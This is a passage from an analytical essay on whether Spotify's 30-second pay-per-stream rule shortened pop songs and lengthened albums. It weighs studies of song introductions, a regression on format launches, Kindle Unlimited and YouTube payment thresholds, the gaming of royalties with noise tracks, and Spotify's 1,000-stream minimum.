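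Albums by big stars have a similar effect. When fans play a new album from start to finish, tracks not released as singles can reach the top ten for a week or two. Ten of the 64 top-ten songs of 2025 came from Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl*, and only one of them, "The Fate of Ophelia", is among the 22 that lasted. The other nine make up more than a fifth of the short-lived group. The running times on this one album could therefore explain part of the 12-second gap between lasting and short-lived hits.

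The UCLA analysis avoids some of these problems because it includes songs that never charted. But its songs from 1990 are those still available on Spotify thirty years later, which may not be typical of what musicians recorded at the time. Schnidman's comparison mixes popularity with age. The songs in the 2018 listening sample averaged 3:39, longer than the songs that entered Spotify's US top 200 between 2017 and 2021, but their average release year was 2012, compared with 2017 for the charting songs. None of these series follows the same artists over many years and times everything they released, which would come closer to measuring how they write. Still, the long decline appears in British number ones, the whole Hot 100 and the wider catalogue, so selection could explain it only if different biases happened to produce the same trend in all three. There is much less evidence for the rise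 since 2019.

### The disappearing introduction

Introductions have changed more than overall length. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin analysed 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 for *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2018). The songs came from Billboard's year-end top tens, according to SBS's *How music streaming is changing the sound and style of pop songs*. For each song, Léveillé Gauvin recorded the tempo, the number of words in the title, the time before the voice enters, the time before the singer mentions the title, and how much the lyrics focus on the singer. Léveillé Gauvin hypothesised that growing competition for listeners' attention had made songs faster and more direct.

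Four of the five measures moved in the predicted direction. *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (Crane, 2017) reports that the average time before the singing starts fell by 78%, from more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s to about five seconds by 2015. Tempo rose by about 8%, titles got shorter, and singers reached the title about 18% sooner after they started singing. The fifth measure, self-focus in the lyrics, showed no clear change. Starship's "Nothing's Gonna Stop Us Now" (1987) has about 22 seconds of music before the first words and takes well over a minute to reach its title. Maroon 5's "Sugar" (2015) has an introduction half as long and reaches its title within 40 seconds.

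Most of this fall seems to have happened before many people in the United States used streaming. Spotify launched there in 2011, so 25 of the 30 years in the study came earlier. Crane's article mentions an exception to the trend, Gotye's "Somebody That I Used to Know" (2012), whose 20-second introduction was four times the average. If that means the average for the same year, introductions were already down to about five seconds a year after Spotify's US launch.

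In a second study, Léveillé Gauvin tested whether more direct songs are also more popular. The study paired each of 60 popular songs from 2015 with a less popular song by the same artist, using streaming figures from Spotify. Comparing songs by the same artist removes differences in fame, which would otherwise outweigh differences between the songs. The results supported none of the hypotheses.

This result is consistent with the first study. If artists had come to open all their songs quickly, their hits and their failures would have equally short introductions, and the pairs would show no difference. But the result counts against the idea that a quick opening makes a particular song more popular. A comparison of 60 pairs would often miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so quick openings may still give a modest advantage.

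*Catering to the impatient digital listener* (2024) extended the first study to 2020. It kept four of the original measures and replaced self-focus with song length. It used the Billboard top tens from 1986 to 2020 and compared them with Spotify's top tens from 2016 to 2020. If streaming had sped up the change, the trends should have steepened in the later years, or Spotify's hits should have been more direct than Billboard's. The study found that most of the trends continued, but it found only weak evidence that Spotify had strengthened them.

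Such a push would have been hard to detect even if it existed. An introduction that averages five seconds can't lose another 15, so the trend had to flatten whatever happened to songwriters' incentives. The Hot 100 also counts streams, so many of the same songs appear on both charts. Spotify's side of the comparison covers only five years. Song length had further to fall than introductions did, which may be why Schnidman's series for length shows a faster decline in the 2010s even though the evidence of acceleration across all five features is weak.

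### First choruses and recent hits

Hit Songs Deconstructed reports that among the top-ten songs of 2025, introductions averaged 11 seconds in songs that lasted ten weeks or more and 17 seconds in the rest. These averages aren't comparable with Léveillé Gauvin's five seconds, so they don't show that introductions have grown longer again. Léveillé Gauvin timed the music before the voice enters. Hit Songs Deconstructed times the introduction as a section of the song, and singers often hum, talk or sing a line of the chorus before the first verse.

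The six-second gap between the two groups is weak evidence for the link between quick openings and success that Léveillé Gauvin did not find, because the groups consist of different artists and more than a fifth of the short-lived songs come from the Taylor Swift album. The pairs of songs by the same artist are the better test, although they are ten years older.

Some hits have also brought the chorus forward. In 2019, nearly 40% of chart-topping songs reached it within 15 seconds, about four times the share in 2000, according to InsideHook's *Yes, Pop Songs Are Getting a Lot Shorter. Here's Why* (2019). Among top-ten songs in 2025, those that lasted had shorter introductions than those that faded sooner, but more of them had a pre-chorus (73% compared with 40%), a passage that builds up to the chorus and so delays it. Teddy Swims's "Lose Control", which spent 80 weeks in the top ten, reaches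 its chorus only after 40 seconds, when a play has already earned its royalty.

The best-known counterexample is "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd. Chien reports that it had 4.75 billion plays as of April 2025, more than any other song on Spotify. Its introduction lasts almost 30 seconds, so a listener who skipped it when the singing started would almost have generated a payment. Its success shows that a long introduction needn't stop a song from becoming a hit on a service where listeners can easily skip, but one song can't disprove a trend in the average, and The Weeknd was already a star whose fans had reason to wait.

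## Separating the payment rule from other causes

Hit songs shortened faster in the 2010s, when streaming took over the American music business, and this timing is the main reason people blame the 30-second rule. But in the same years skipping became easier, recommender systems spread, TikTok appeared and hip-hop became the most popular genre. Any of these could have shortened songs even if the services had paid differently.

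### The case for the payment rule

Before streaming, songwriters and labels earned their money mostly from sales, and a sale paid the same however often the buyer played the record. Streaming services pay for each play, so earnings depend on how many plays fit into an hour. The Economist's *The economics of streaming is changing pop songs* (2019) gave this explanation and illustrated the older style with U2's "Where the Streets Have No Name" (1987), whose first words come after nearly two minutes. By 2018 streaming brought in 80% of the American music industry's revenue, so few labels could ignore its payment rule.

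The decline also seems to have sped up as streaming grew. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, citing a 2023 study by Meyn and colleagues, report that songs have shortened by 2.5 seconds a year, and by 10% over the last five years. At 2.5 seconds a year, a song of three and a half minutes would lose only about 6% in five years, so both figures can be right only if songs have shortened faster recently than over the long run. And songs shortened in all five genres Chien tracks, as one would expect from a rule that applies to every genre.

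Listeners don't seem to have wanted shorter songs either. Schnidman tested this with Spotify's daily top 200 in the United States from 2017 to 2021. Longer songs drew slightly fewer streams at the start of the period, but over the five years the relationship moved in their favour by about 3%, roughly enough to cancel that disadvantage. In a separate model of which songs listeners choose from the weekly top 50, tastes also moved towards longer songs. However, both tests begin in 2017, so they don't show what listeners wanted when the decline in song length sped up earlier in the decade.

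The payment rule explains shorter introductions less well. Most of the shortening happened before Spotify reached the United States. The rule also gives songwriters a reason to keep people listening for 30 seconds, which doesn't obviously require the singing to start within five seconds.

### What the other explanations predict

The oldest rival explanation is the recording format. According to Chien, the 78 rpm records of the early twentieth century held three to five minutes a side at full quality, an LP held about 22 minutes a side, and a CD held up to 74 minutes in all. Songs were longest when CDs dominated. In 2003 Apple opened the iTunes store, which sold single songs for 99 cents regardless of length. Downloads could therefore have removed any reason to fill a CD with long tracks. Downloads fit the timing of the British decline, which began before streaming, but they don't explain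 why American hits shortened faster after 2011.

Skipping became easier in stages, from CD players to digital libraries to streaming. Easier skipping should affect openings most, since impatient listeners leave early. *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms* (2020) fits a statistical model to the moments at which people skip, and finds a similar pattern across genres, for free and paying users, and whether or not the song was recommended. The model's parameters also hardly change with song length, except that skipping in anticipation is steeper for shorter tracks. So easier skipping may well explain the quicker openings in every genre, but it is less likely to explain the fall in total length.

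TikTok, an app for short videos often set to clips of songs, became popular in the United States only around 2018, so it can't have caused the drop in average song length between 2013 and 2018, though it may have contributed to the very short hits of 2019. The best natural experiment on TikTok, a dispute between Universal and the app, provides evidence about plays but not about whether artists wrote differently. *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024) examines the dispute and discusses another team's finding that Universal songs used on TikTok before the dispute then gained modestly on Spotify, which suggests that TikTok had been replacing some paid streaming.

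Hip-hop could have shortened songs in other genres too. The music professor Charlie Harding told Chien that singers such as Ed Sheeran have adopted the cadence of rap. Harding also pointed to home recording, which lets people write over a repeating loop and look for the best melody instead of finishing a song before they pay for a studio. If rap's influence and home recording shortened songs, hip-hop should have shortened most, and it did, along with Latin music. But hip-hop also topped the charts for five years in a row, so its artists had a lot to gain from pay per stream. The payment rule therefore predicts the same ranking of genres.

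| Cause | When songs should shorten | Where the effect should be largest | A rise in length since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per stream | During the 2010s, as streaming revenue grew | Artists who depend on streaming income | Needs another cause |
| Downloads | From 2003 | Music sold as single songs | Needs another cause |
| Easy skipping | Gradually, since the CD | Openings, in every genre | Needs another cause |
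| Recommender systems | From about 2015 | Songs that depend on recommendations | Possible if the software changed |
| TikTok | From about 2018 | Songs promoted through clips | Unexpected while the app is popular |
| Hip-hop's influence | As hip-hop became popular | Hip-hop and genres that borrow from it | Expected if its influence fades |

The evidence that songs have grown longer since 2019 is weak, but if they have, the payment rule can't be the reason. The threshold is still 30 seconds, and the minimum number of streams that Spotify introduced in 2024 doesn't affect hits. The rule could still have shortened songs to a new level before fashion lengthened them again. In April 2025 Harding expected a similar shift, because listeners tired of short clips might turn to long, immersive music. But if songs have grown longer, the rule explains at most part of the history, and anyone who credits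 it with the whole fall has to explain why it stopped working.

### Fitting song length to launch dates

Schnidman's paper is the most detailed attempt to measure what streaming did to songs. It starts with a regression on 6,879 observations of songs from 1940 to 2022 that reached the Hot 100:

$$\text{Duration}_j=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k\,\mathbf 1\{\text{format }k\text{ was available when song }j\text{ came out}\}+\epsilon_j$$

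Each term in the sum is zero before a format launches and $\beta_k$ from then on, so the regression describes the history of song length as a series of steps, one for each launch. The running total of Schnidman's coefficients gives the level after each step, relative to the level before the first launch.

| Launch | Step | Average length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Before vinyl) | | 3:01 |
| Vinyl | −21 seconds | 2:40 |
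| Cassette | +49 seconds | 3:30 |
| CD | +53 seconds | 4:23 |
| Digital sales | −21 seconds | 4:02 |
| Streaming (2011) | −12 seconds | 3:50 |
| Recommender systems (2015) | −24 seconds | 3:26 |

Schnidman associates streaming and recommender systems with a combined fall of 40 seconds, but the two steps in the regression add up to 36. The step for digital sales is almost as large as the one for recommender systems, although downloads had no 30-second threshold and paid nothing for repeated plays. The largest recent step came in 2015, four years after the payment rule took effect. Someone who attributes the fall to the payment rule can reply that streaming earned little in 2011 and most of the industry's money by 2018, so the rule's effect should have arrived late. The regression can't be used to choose between these readings, because its last step includes everything that changed after 2015.

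The regression also can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline. Suppose songs had shortened by three seconds every year from 2003 to 2022, with no sudden change in 2011 or 2015. The midpoints of the download period (2003 to 2010), the early streaming period (2011 to 2014) and the recommender period (2015 to 2022) are spaced six years apart. With equal numbers of songs each year, the regression would show a drop of 18 seconds for streaming and another 18 for recommender systems. The total drop would be 36 seconds, the same as in the real data.

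Schnidman also ran Chow tests, which compare one straight line through all the years with separate lines before and after a chosen date. Separate lines fit significantly better for both 2011 and 2015. But hits got longer until about 1990 and shorter afterwards, so a single line fits badly, and splitting it at many other dates would probably also improve the fit significantly.

The analysis lacks a comparison group of songs exposed to the same fashions but unaffected by streaming. Schnidman acknowledges that the analysis does not establish a cause or a mechanism, and builds a more elaborate model for that purpose.

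### Whether listeners or recommenders penalise length

The model uses the 2018 sample of Spotify listening to estimate how a song's features affect the chance that somebody plays it for 30 seconds and, separately, the chance that somebody plays it to the end. Schnidman reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the ratio for song length is the number those odds are multiplied by when a song is one standard deviation, or 68 seconds, longer.

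The ratio for reaching 30 seconds is 0.984 when listeners find the song themselves and 0.970 when the recommender supplies it. Either ratio lowers the average rate of 57% to between 56% and 57%, so listeners are only slightly less likely to reach that point in longer songs. Both ratios are below one, although Schnidman's introduction says that listeners are more likely to play longer songs. The ratio for finishing a song is 0.826, which lowers the average rate of 33% to about 29%. Schnidman treats this estimate as the recommender's preference and concludes that Spotify's system "systematically surfaces shorter songs".

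The data don't support that conclusion, because the outcome in this part of the model is whether a listener finished the song. Whether the recommender offered it is a different question. Schnidman's reason for equating the two is that Spotify's recommender reportedly rewards completed plays. But people finish long songs less often anyway, simply because there is more time in which to leave. If listeners left at a constant rate between the 30-second mark and the end of an average song, which lasts 219 seconds, the share who finish a song 68 seconds longer would be

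$$0.33\times\left(\frac{0.33}{0.57}\right)^{68/189}\approx 0.27$$

That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.76, a larger penalty than Schnidman found. So we might see the estimate of 0.826 even if listeners did not dislike long songs and the recommender did not penalize them. The model also explains very little of which listeners finish which songs, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.008.

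The underlying idea may still be right. If Spotify does promote songs that people finish, short songs have an advantage whether or not anyone intended it. One could test this by comparing the songs the recommender offered with similar songs it could have offered but didn't, and Spotify has those records. Under the 2011 contract, however, Spotify could owe a fee for every stream on the free tier, which Schnidman notes gave it a reason to prefer longer songs.

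### Replacing the recommender with chance

Schnidman then simulates what would happen if Spotify recommended songs at random. The simulation uses 749 songs released in the first nine months of 2018 that reached Spotify's top 200. It creates 500 artificial listeners, gives each a session of 15 older songs, and calculates how likely they are to play each new release. Every new song has a 25% chance of being recommended. If a song's expected revenue is then less than its estimated cost, Schnidman assumes the label would not have released it.

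Under random recommendations, 248 of the 749 songs lose money. The 501 that remain profitable average 210 seconds, and the others average 202. The claim in the paper's abstract that songs would be "8 seconds longer on average" without the recommender comes from this difference. The difference in averages is statistically significant, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of lengths, shows no significant difference ($p=0.21$). The groups differ much more in tempo, with profitable songs at 140 beats a minute and the rest at 94.

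Eight seconds is also the wrong comparison for a claim about what the recommender changed. All 749 songs did come out, and their average length was

$$\frac{501\times 209.9+248\times 201.5}{749}\approx 207.2\text{ seconds}$$

In the simulation, dropping the unprofitable songs from a fixed list raises the average length by less than three seconds, to 209.9 seconds. The increase comes entirely from removing songs, because no artist in the simulation writes a longer song or adds an introduction. People who say that streaming changed pop music usually mean that artists changed how they write songs.

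The result also depends on costs that Schnidman can't observe. He infers them from each song's expected revenue and its label's usual profit margins, then relates them to features of the song. For songs of about average length, the estimated cost falls as length rises, so longer songs may stay profitable partly because the model assigns them lower costs. In the November 2024 version, Schnidman estimated the cost of a top-200 song at $170,000 and the gap in length at 33 seconds. In the 2026 version, the estimates are $1.9 million and 8 seconds. The new cost is more plausible, since a radio report put the full cost of one Rihanna single at about $1.4 million in 2018 dollars. But the estimated gap shrank by three-quarters between drafts, which suggests the result is fragile.

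Another simulation recommends songs in proportion to their popularity. According to the introduction, this would make songs 3 seconds shorter, but in the results the profitable songs are 3 seconds longer than the unprofitable ones, and the difference isn't significant. Schnidman estimates that listeners' welfare would be 1.9% lower with random recommendations than with the existing recommender, and 5.3% lower with popularity-based ones.

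Neither simulation shows the effect of the payment rule, because Schnidman keeps the threshold and the royalty formula the same throughout. To study the rule with this model, one would have to change it, for example to pay for the same songs by the second, and also let artists choose how long to make their songs.

### Kindle Unlimited: from borrows to pages

Amazon once changed how it pays for e-books in almost exactly the way that would be informative in music. Its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, pays self-published authors from a monthly fund. Until the end of June 2015, an author's share depended on how many times subscribers borrowed their books. From July, it depended on how many pages subscribers read, counting each page only the first time a customer read it, according to the announcement reproduced by BroadwayWorld. This is like a music service switching from paying per stream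 to paying per second while keeping the common pool.

Authors had complained that short books earned as much as long ones, Fortune (2015) reported. Under Amazon's new pay-per-page rule, a 500-page book could earn twice as much as a 250-page one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How will Amazon's new pay-per-page model change e-books?*. To prevent cheating, Amazon counts standardised pages, so a larger font or wider spacing adds nothing, as Engadget's *Amazon will pay some authors based on how many pages you read* (2015) explains. Some authors still worried that the rule would favour cliffhangers over more complex books.

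Some writers of long books did well. *Welcome to the jungle* (Overland, 2015) reports that the novelist J. A. Konrath earned $2,892 from one novel in the first month and attributed this to readers finishing it. But neither one author's income nor the fund's totals can show whether authors in general began to write longer books. *Also From 2015* (Cader, 2016) reports a December fund of $13.5 million and an American rate of $0.004609 a page, down from $0.00492. The fund had grown while the rate fell, so subscribers must have read more pages, but possibly because there were more subscribers. Comparing rates over time is harder still because Amazon began to set them separately for each country that November (Cader, 2015, *Trick Rather Than Treat?*).

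These reports document the rule and the reactions to it, but none measures book length. The change would still be a good one to study because it happened on a known date, reversed the reward for short works, and left authors outside the programme unaffected, so they could serve as a comparison group. The main difficulty is that authors choose whether to enrol. If writers of short stories left after July 2015, the average book in the programme would become longer even if nobody changed how they write. A study would have to follow individual authors from before the change, including those who left.

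### YouTube's ten-minute threshold

Such a study exists for YouTube. The platform allowed any number of advertising breaks in videos of ten minutes or more, but only one in shorter videos. Few YouTubers knew this until November 2015, when YouTube released an editing tool that made the option of multiple breaks visible to everyone. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2021) used the tool's release to study how creators respond to such a rule.

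The data cover more than a million videos from 15,877 German channels between January 2013 and January 2017. Kerkhof included only channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. Before November 2015, video lengths were distributed smoothly around the ten-minute threshold. Afterwards, videos clustered just past it, especially on channels whose videos had already been close to that length. The share of videos lasting between 10 and 14 minutes rose on channels with advertising but not on those without it. A general fashion for longer videos should have affected both groups, and the music evidence lacks a comparison that could test for such a fashion.

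Kerkhof mainly wanted to know what else changed when channels moved past the threshold. Comparing them with channels that didn't would be misleading, since the most commercially minded YouTubers might differ in other ways. Kerkhof therefore used each channel's typical video length before November 2015 as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a channel crosses the threshold but should have no other connection with the outcome. A YouTuber who already made nine-minute videos could easily reach ten, and had not chosen nine minutes with the rule in mind. Each extra minute of typical length before November 2015 raised a channel's chance of crossing by about 2.9 percentage points.

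The option to show more advertisements made YouTubers about 20 percentage points less likely to cover mainstream topics, which Kerkhof defines by the most-viewed 1% of keywords in each category. That is a drop of roughly half from the starting rate. Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers who dislike advertisements can easily leave a channel that covers the same topics as everybody else, so a YouTuber who wants to show more of them does better in a niche. The share of positive ratings also fell by about 4 percentage points from 91%. Videos may have become worse, or viewers may have rated them lower because of the extra advertisements, and it isn't possible to tell which from the ratings. Kerkhof's published version in *The Economic Journal* (2024) keeps the main conclusion that more room for advertising made content more varied.

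The study has limits as a comparison for songs. Kerkhof could not observe how many breaks most videos had, so the results show the effect of being allowed to show more advertisements, rather than of showing them. They apply to YouTubers whose behaviour depended on how close their videos already were to ten minutes, and YouTubers who would have crossed that threshold anyway, or never, may differ. The 20-point estimate concerns topics. On length, Kerkhof shows that videos cluster past the threshold but does not estimate how many minutes the rule added to the average video.

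Kerkhof's estimate of the increase in music videos crossing the ten-minute threshold is close to zero, probably because a music clip usually lasts three to five minutes and can't easily be stretched to ten. This shows that creators don't always adapt their work to a payment rule. But it is weak evidence that songs would stay the same length if a rule rewarded a smaller change, since trimming 20 seconds from a song is much easier than doubling its length.

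A second test is possible because YouTube lowered the threshold from ten minutes to eight in July 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Turns On Post-Roll Ads By Default On All 10-Minute, Monetizing Videos* (2021). If the rule caused the clustering, the cluster should have moved to just past eight minutes, while video lengths on channels without advertising should not have changed.

### A test that would settle the music case

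Researchers can't look for the same clustering in song lengths. YouTube's threshold applies to the length of the video, but Spotify's applies to how long somebody listens, so a three-minute song and a four-minute song both qualify. Researchers could instead look at where hooks and first choruses fall within songs. If songwriters aim at the threshold, these should cluster shortly before 30 seconds, and the cluster should be missing from songs written before streaming. If songwriters are only trying to stop people from skipping, there is no reason for a cluster at that point in particular.

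The launch dates of streaming services allow a partial test of why songs got shorter. Services started in Europe a few years before they reached the United States. If streaming shortened songs, hits by European artists who sold mainly at home should have begun to shorten faster a few years before American hits did. This pattern would distinguish the effect of streaming from that of worldwide fashions such as hip-hop, but not the effect of the payment rule from that of easy skipping, because every country got both at once.

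Only a change in the payment rule can separate its effect from other causes. A service could assign artists at random to two royalty pools, fix each pool's share of the money in advance, and pay one pool per stream and the other per second. Listeners, the recommender and the rest of the service would be the same for both groups. After several years, long enough for artists to write new material, researchers would compare the length of everything the two groups had released, including songs that never charted. If pay per stream shortens songs, the group paid per stream should have released shorter ones. If the cause is instead skipping, TikTok or fashion, there should be no difference between the groups.

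The experiment would not need to be enormous. Songs in Spotify's American top 200 have a standard deviation of 54 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-second difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 54^2}{10^2}\approx 460\text{ songs}$$

The experiment would need more songs if each artist contributed several, since songs by the same artist tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference of 5 seconds would take four times as many. The bigger obstacles are that labels would have to agree to new contracts, and that artists release the same recording on every service. As long as the other services still paid per stream, artists in the per-second pool would still have some reason to write short songs, and the experiment would understate the effect of the rule.

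## Release strategy, abuse of the rule and the services' corrections

When a service pays per stream, musicians can earn more by releasing more tracks as well as shorter ones. Albums by the biggest stars have grown a good deal. Billboard's *What Kind of Advantage Do Longer Albums Have in the Streaming Age?* (2023) gives averages for the year's top ten albums at four points since 1977. The last column shows the minutes divided by the number of tracks.

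| Year | Tracks per album | Minutes per album | Average track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 10.3 | 45.1 | 4:23 |
| 1992 | 11.9 | 51.1 | 4:18 |
| 2014 | 13.2 | 51.9 | 3:56 |
| 2022 | 19.1 | 69.9 | 3:40 |

Top albums gained almost six tracks in the eight years after 2014, compared with 1.3 in the 22 years before. Someone who played a top album from start to finish in 2022 produced 45% more streams than in 2014 but spent 35% more time listening, because the tracks also got shorter. The end of physical limits on album length explains little of this, because the average top album, at 70 minutes, would still fit on a CD.

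An older payment rule had kept some albums short. Record labels limited the number of tracks on which they would pay mechanical royalties, the fees publishers receive when a label reproduces a composition. According to Billboard, albums often stopped at ten tracks for this reason, particularly in country music.

Ten albums a year is a small sample, and all of them are by stars. The website Components looked at the whole Billboard 200, the main American album chart, up to 2018. Album length rose steeply when Components counted an album every time it appeared on the chart, but showed little lasting trend when it counted each album once. This means long albums were taking up more of the chart, but the typical album that reached it was not getting much longer.

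Artists have also been releasing more singles. Stat Significant's *Are Albums Obsolete in the Streaming Era?* reports that the average number of tracks per release in Discogs, a database of recordings, has fallen steadily since about 2000, mainly because singles and other very short releases became more common. Albums can get longer while this average falls. An artist who replaces one 12-track album with a 20-track album and four singles goes from 12 tracks per release to 4.8. The decline began well before streaming, so payment per stream can't have started it. About 70% of artists still release their music in sets of ten to fourteen tracks.

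The evidence on how often artists release albums is mostly anecdotal. Billboard says artists in the late 1970s often made one every year and now take at least two or three years. But in Michigan Public's *Why don't artists let their albums breathe?*, the critic Hazel Cills names several stars who released albums in both 2024 and 2025, including Sabrina Carpenter and Tyler, the Creator.

### Royalties and the album chart

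Critics of long albums often confuse the royalty rule with a chart rule that also counts streams. Billboard introduced the chart rule in 2014, when it began to include streaming in its album chart and counted 1,500 on-demand streams of an album's songs as one album sale. In 2016 the Recording Industry Association of America adopted the same formula for gold and platinum awards, as Rolling Stone India reports.

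A CD sale counts once, no matter how many tracks are on the disc. Under the 2014 formula, fans had to stream a 12-track album 125 times from start to finish to equal one sale, but a 36-track album only 42 times. The ratio has since changed, and The Sage News' *Albums and Length* describes a later revision that gave streams by paying subscribers more weight than free ones.

The chart rule rewards artists with publicity instead of money. Unlike the royalty rule, it also depends on whether songs are grouped into an album. Ten songs with a million streams each earn the same royalties whether the artist releases them separately or together, but the album chart adds up their streams only if the songs belong to the same album.

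| Practice | Effect on royalties | Effect on album chart position |
|---|---|---|
| More tracks on an album | Higher if the extra tracks add plays | Higher for the same reason |
| Deluxe edition with bonus tracks | Higher if the bonus tracks add plays | Higher, because new streams count towards the original album |
| Steady single releases | Higher if each single adds plays | None until an album includes the singles |
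| Shorter songs | Higher if listening time stays the same | Higher for the same reason |

Deluxe editions show the chart rule's effect most clearly. Justin Bieber released the 21-track *Swag* in July 2025 and the 23-track *Swag II* about two months later. *Swag* then rose from number 17 to number 4, which Cills attributes partly to Billboard's decision to combine the two albums' streams. If Bieber had released the new songs as an unrelated album, the same plays would have earned the same royalties but would not have counted toward *Swag*'s chart position.

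The country singer Morgan Wallen released all 36 songs on *One Thing at a Time* (2023) at once, after his team had cut the list from about 100. Fox Business' *Morgan Wallen’s chart-domination strategy?* calls this a "reverse deluxe". The album opened with the equivalent of 501,000 sales. Billboard estimates that it would have opened with 360,000 without its 18 least popular tracks, which drew 170.3 million streams that week. Those figures imply that about 1,200 streams counted as one sale by then.

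Billboard's estimate assumes that fans would not have played the other 18 songs more if the album had been shorter. Some fans surely would have, so the extra tracks probably added fewer than 141,000 sales. They made no difference to the ranking, since by Billboard's estimate the 18-track version would still have finished well ahead of the number two album. But they earned royalties, and the label could promote all 36 songs with one campaign.

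It is hard to tell whether the chart rule or the royalty rule did more to lengthen albums. In Andscape's *The coming battle over rap album lengths*, Lil Wayne's manager Mack Maine recalls people urging them to add tracks to a 2018 album to "get the streams up", which would have helped both royalties and chart position. Artists too small to reach the chart are better evidence, because only royalties give them a reason to add tracks. Most artists still release ten to fourteen tracks at a time, which points towards the chart rule. But stars also have more fans willing to sit through 36 songs, which could also explain why their albums are longer.

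### Silence, rain and bots

Pay per stream favours tracks of about 31 seconds, and some people have released them. The Pocket Gods, a British band, recorded an album of 1,000 songs, none longer than 36 seconds. Playing the whole album takes at most ten hours and produces 1,000 paid streams, five times as many as ten hours of three-minute songs. *Are super-short songs about to take off on Spotify?* (Kelly, 2022) reports that the band's Christopher Lee described the album as part of a campaign for fair royalty rates. Spotify reportedly contacted Lee, who said he could now submit 30-second tracks for its playlists.

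Other people used the same length to make money. Kelly mentions an account called Sleep Fruits Music, which offered several 31-second tracks, including a rain recording with more than 6.5 million streams. In November 2023, Spotify said that some uploaders were cutting recordings of rain, static and whale sounds to 30 seconds and placing them one after another in playlists, where listeners did not notice the joins (Taylor, 2023, *Spotify has had enough of people ‘gaming the system’ to make money*). Pop songs have stayed much longer than 31 seconds partly because cutting them that short would remove most of what people want to hear, whereas someone falling asleep to rain loses nothing when one track ends and the next begins.

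The band Vulfpeck went further with *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks that it asked fans to stream while they slept. If the tracks lasted 31 seconds, a fan who played them for eight hours a night would generate 929 streams a night and nearly 28,000 a month. *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market* (Moreau, Wikström and colleagues, 2024) analyses a French data set in which users averaged about 480 streams a month. The sleeping fan would therefore count the same as 58 average users. If $7 of every $10 subscription goes to artists, pro rata payment would give the band about $406 a month for a fan who pays $10.

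Yu recounts how Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs, used thousands of bot accounts to play them, and was eventually arrested. Vulfpeck's listeners were real, but under pro rata payment both schemes took money from other artists.

### New rules for noise

Since 1 February 2024, Spotify has required noise recordings to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, according to Sounds Great's *Spotify Gaming the System with Noise Recordings*. The rule covers white noise, nature sounds, machine noises, sound effects, wordless ASMR (soft sounds that people find relaxing) and silence. Spotify also lowered the rate for qualifying noise tracks, which earn 80% less than other recordings, according to *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*, a notice from the distributor Soundrop.

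Together the two changes reverse the advantage of noise over music. An hour of 31-second tracks used to produce 116 full-value streams, nearly six times as many as an hour of three-minute songs. An hour of two-minute noise tracks now produces 30 streams at a fifth of the value, which is worth six full-value streams, and an hour of the songs still produces 20. Vulfpeck's 31-second silent tracks would now earn nothing. If the band replaced them with two-minute ones, the sleeping fan would earn it about $21 a month instead of $406.

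The rule still favours the shortest track that qualifies, which is now two minutes long. A lot of money also depends on how noise is defined, since an uploader who adds quiet piano to a rain recording may get it treated as music. The rule doesn't apply to the Pocket Gods' songs, because they are music.

According to Stem's *White Noise*, Deezer, a smaller French service, goes further by replacing noise tracks with its own recordings, which receive no share of the royalties. Noise made up roughly 2% of Deezer's streams, according to the company's figures in Radio X's *Spotify plans to pay 80% less for rain sounds and white noise* (2023). There are no known measurements of how either policy changed the length or number of noise recordings people upload.

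### The 1,000-stream minimum

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams in the past twelve months applies to each recording. An artist with 6,000 streams spread evenly over ten songs therefore earns no recording royalties, while one with 6,000 spread evenly over five songs earns royalties on all of them. This gives artists with very small audiences a reason not to release many tracks. The minimum doesn't apply to compositions, which Spotify still pays for, according to RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties*.

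Spotify argues that these payments were too small to reach anybody. Its *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) reports that tracks below the stream minimum earned an average of two cents a month, and that distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before paying out. At that rate, a single track would take more than eight years to earn $2, though an artist with many such tracks would get there sooner.

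Tracks below the minimum account for about 0.5% of streams, so everyone else's royalties rise by about 0.5%. With four-fifths of a $10 billion royalty pool going to recordings, that comes to $40 million a year. Joost Poort gives the same figure in CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties*, a set of comments by academics. Another estimate, from the head of the company Disc Makers, puts independent musicians' losses in 2024 at $46.9 million, according to RouteNote's *How has Spotify’s 1,000-stream threshold affected indie artists?*

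Spotify said that its new policies would together direct an extra $1 billion to "emerging and professional artists" over five years. The minimum would supply about a fifth of that, at $40 million a year, so most of it would have to come from the measures against noise and fraud.

Poort accepts the minimum as efficient, because making many tiny payments uses up money that rightsholders could otherwise share. Ula Furgal, another contributor to the CREATe collection, objects that paying nothing is hardly the "appropriate and proportionate remuneration" that EU copyright law calls for.

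Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero give the example of an artist with 800 streams, all from two subscribers who listen to nobody else. The artist brings in two subscription fees but earns nothing, and may leave the service and take both subscribers along. As a remedy, they suggest applying a minimum to each listener instead, so that an artist earns from a listener only after a certain number of plays. That would protect artists with a few devoted fans, but it would also give them another reason to make short songs, which reach the required number sooner.

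*Sound Bias* is the most ambitious attempt to measure the minimum's effects, using 42,000 observations over 21 months. It finds that growth in market share fell by 20% for artists with 10,000 to 100,000 listeners, while nearly all the gains went to artists who were already rising. The study attributes this change to the recommender system, mainly because the change was gradual. Spotify had said that the policy would not affect how listeners discover music.

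This is surprising for a rule that moves 0.5% of the money, mostly away from artists with far fewer listeners. A gradual shift could have come from anything else that changed on Spotify in those months. It is also hard to find a proper comparison group, since one group's gain in market share is necessarily another's loss.

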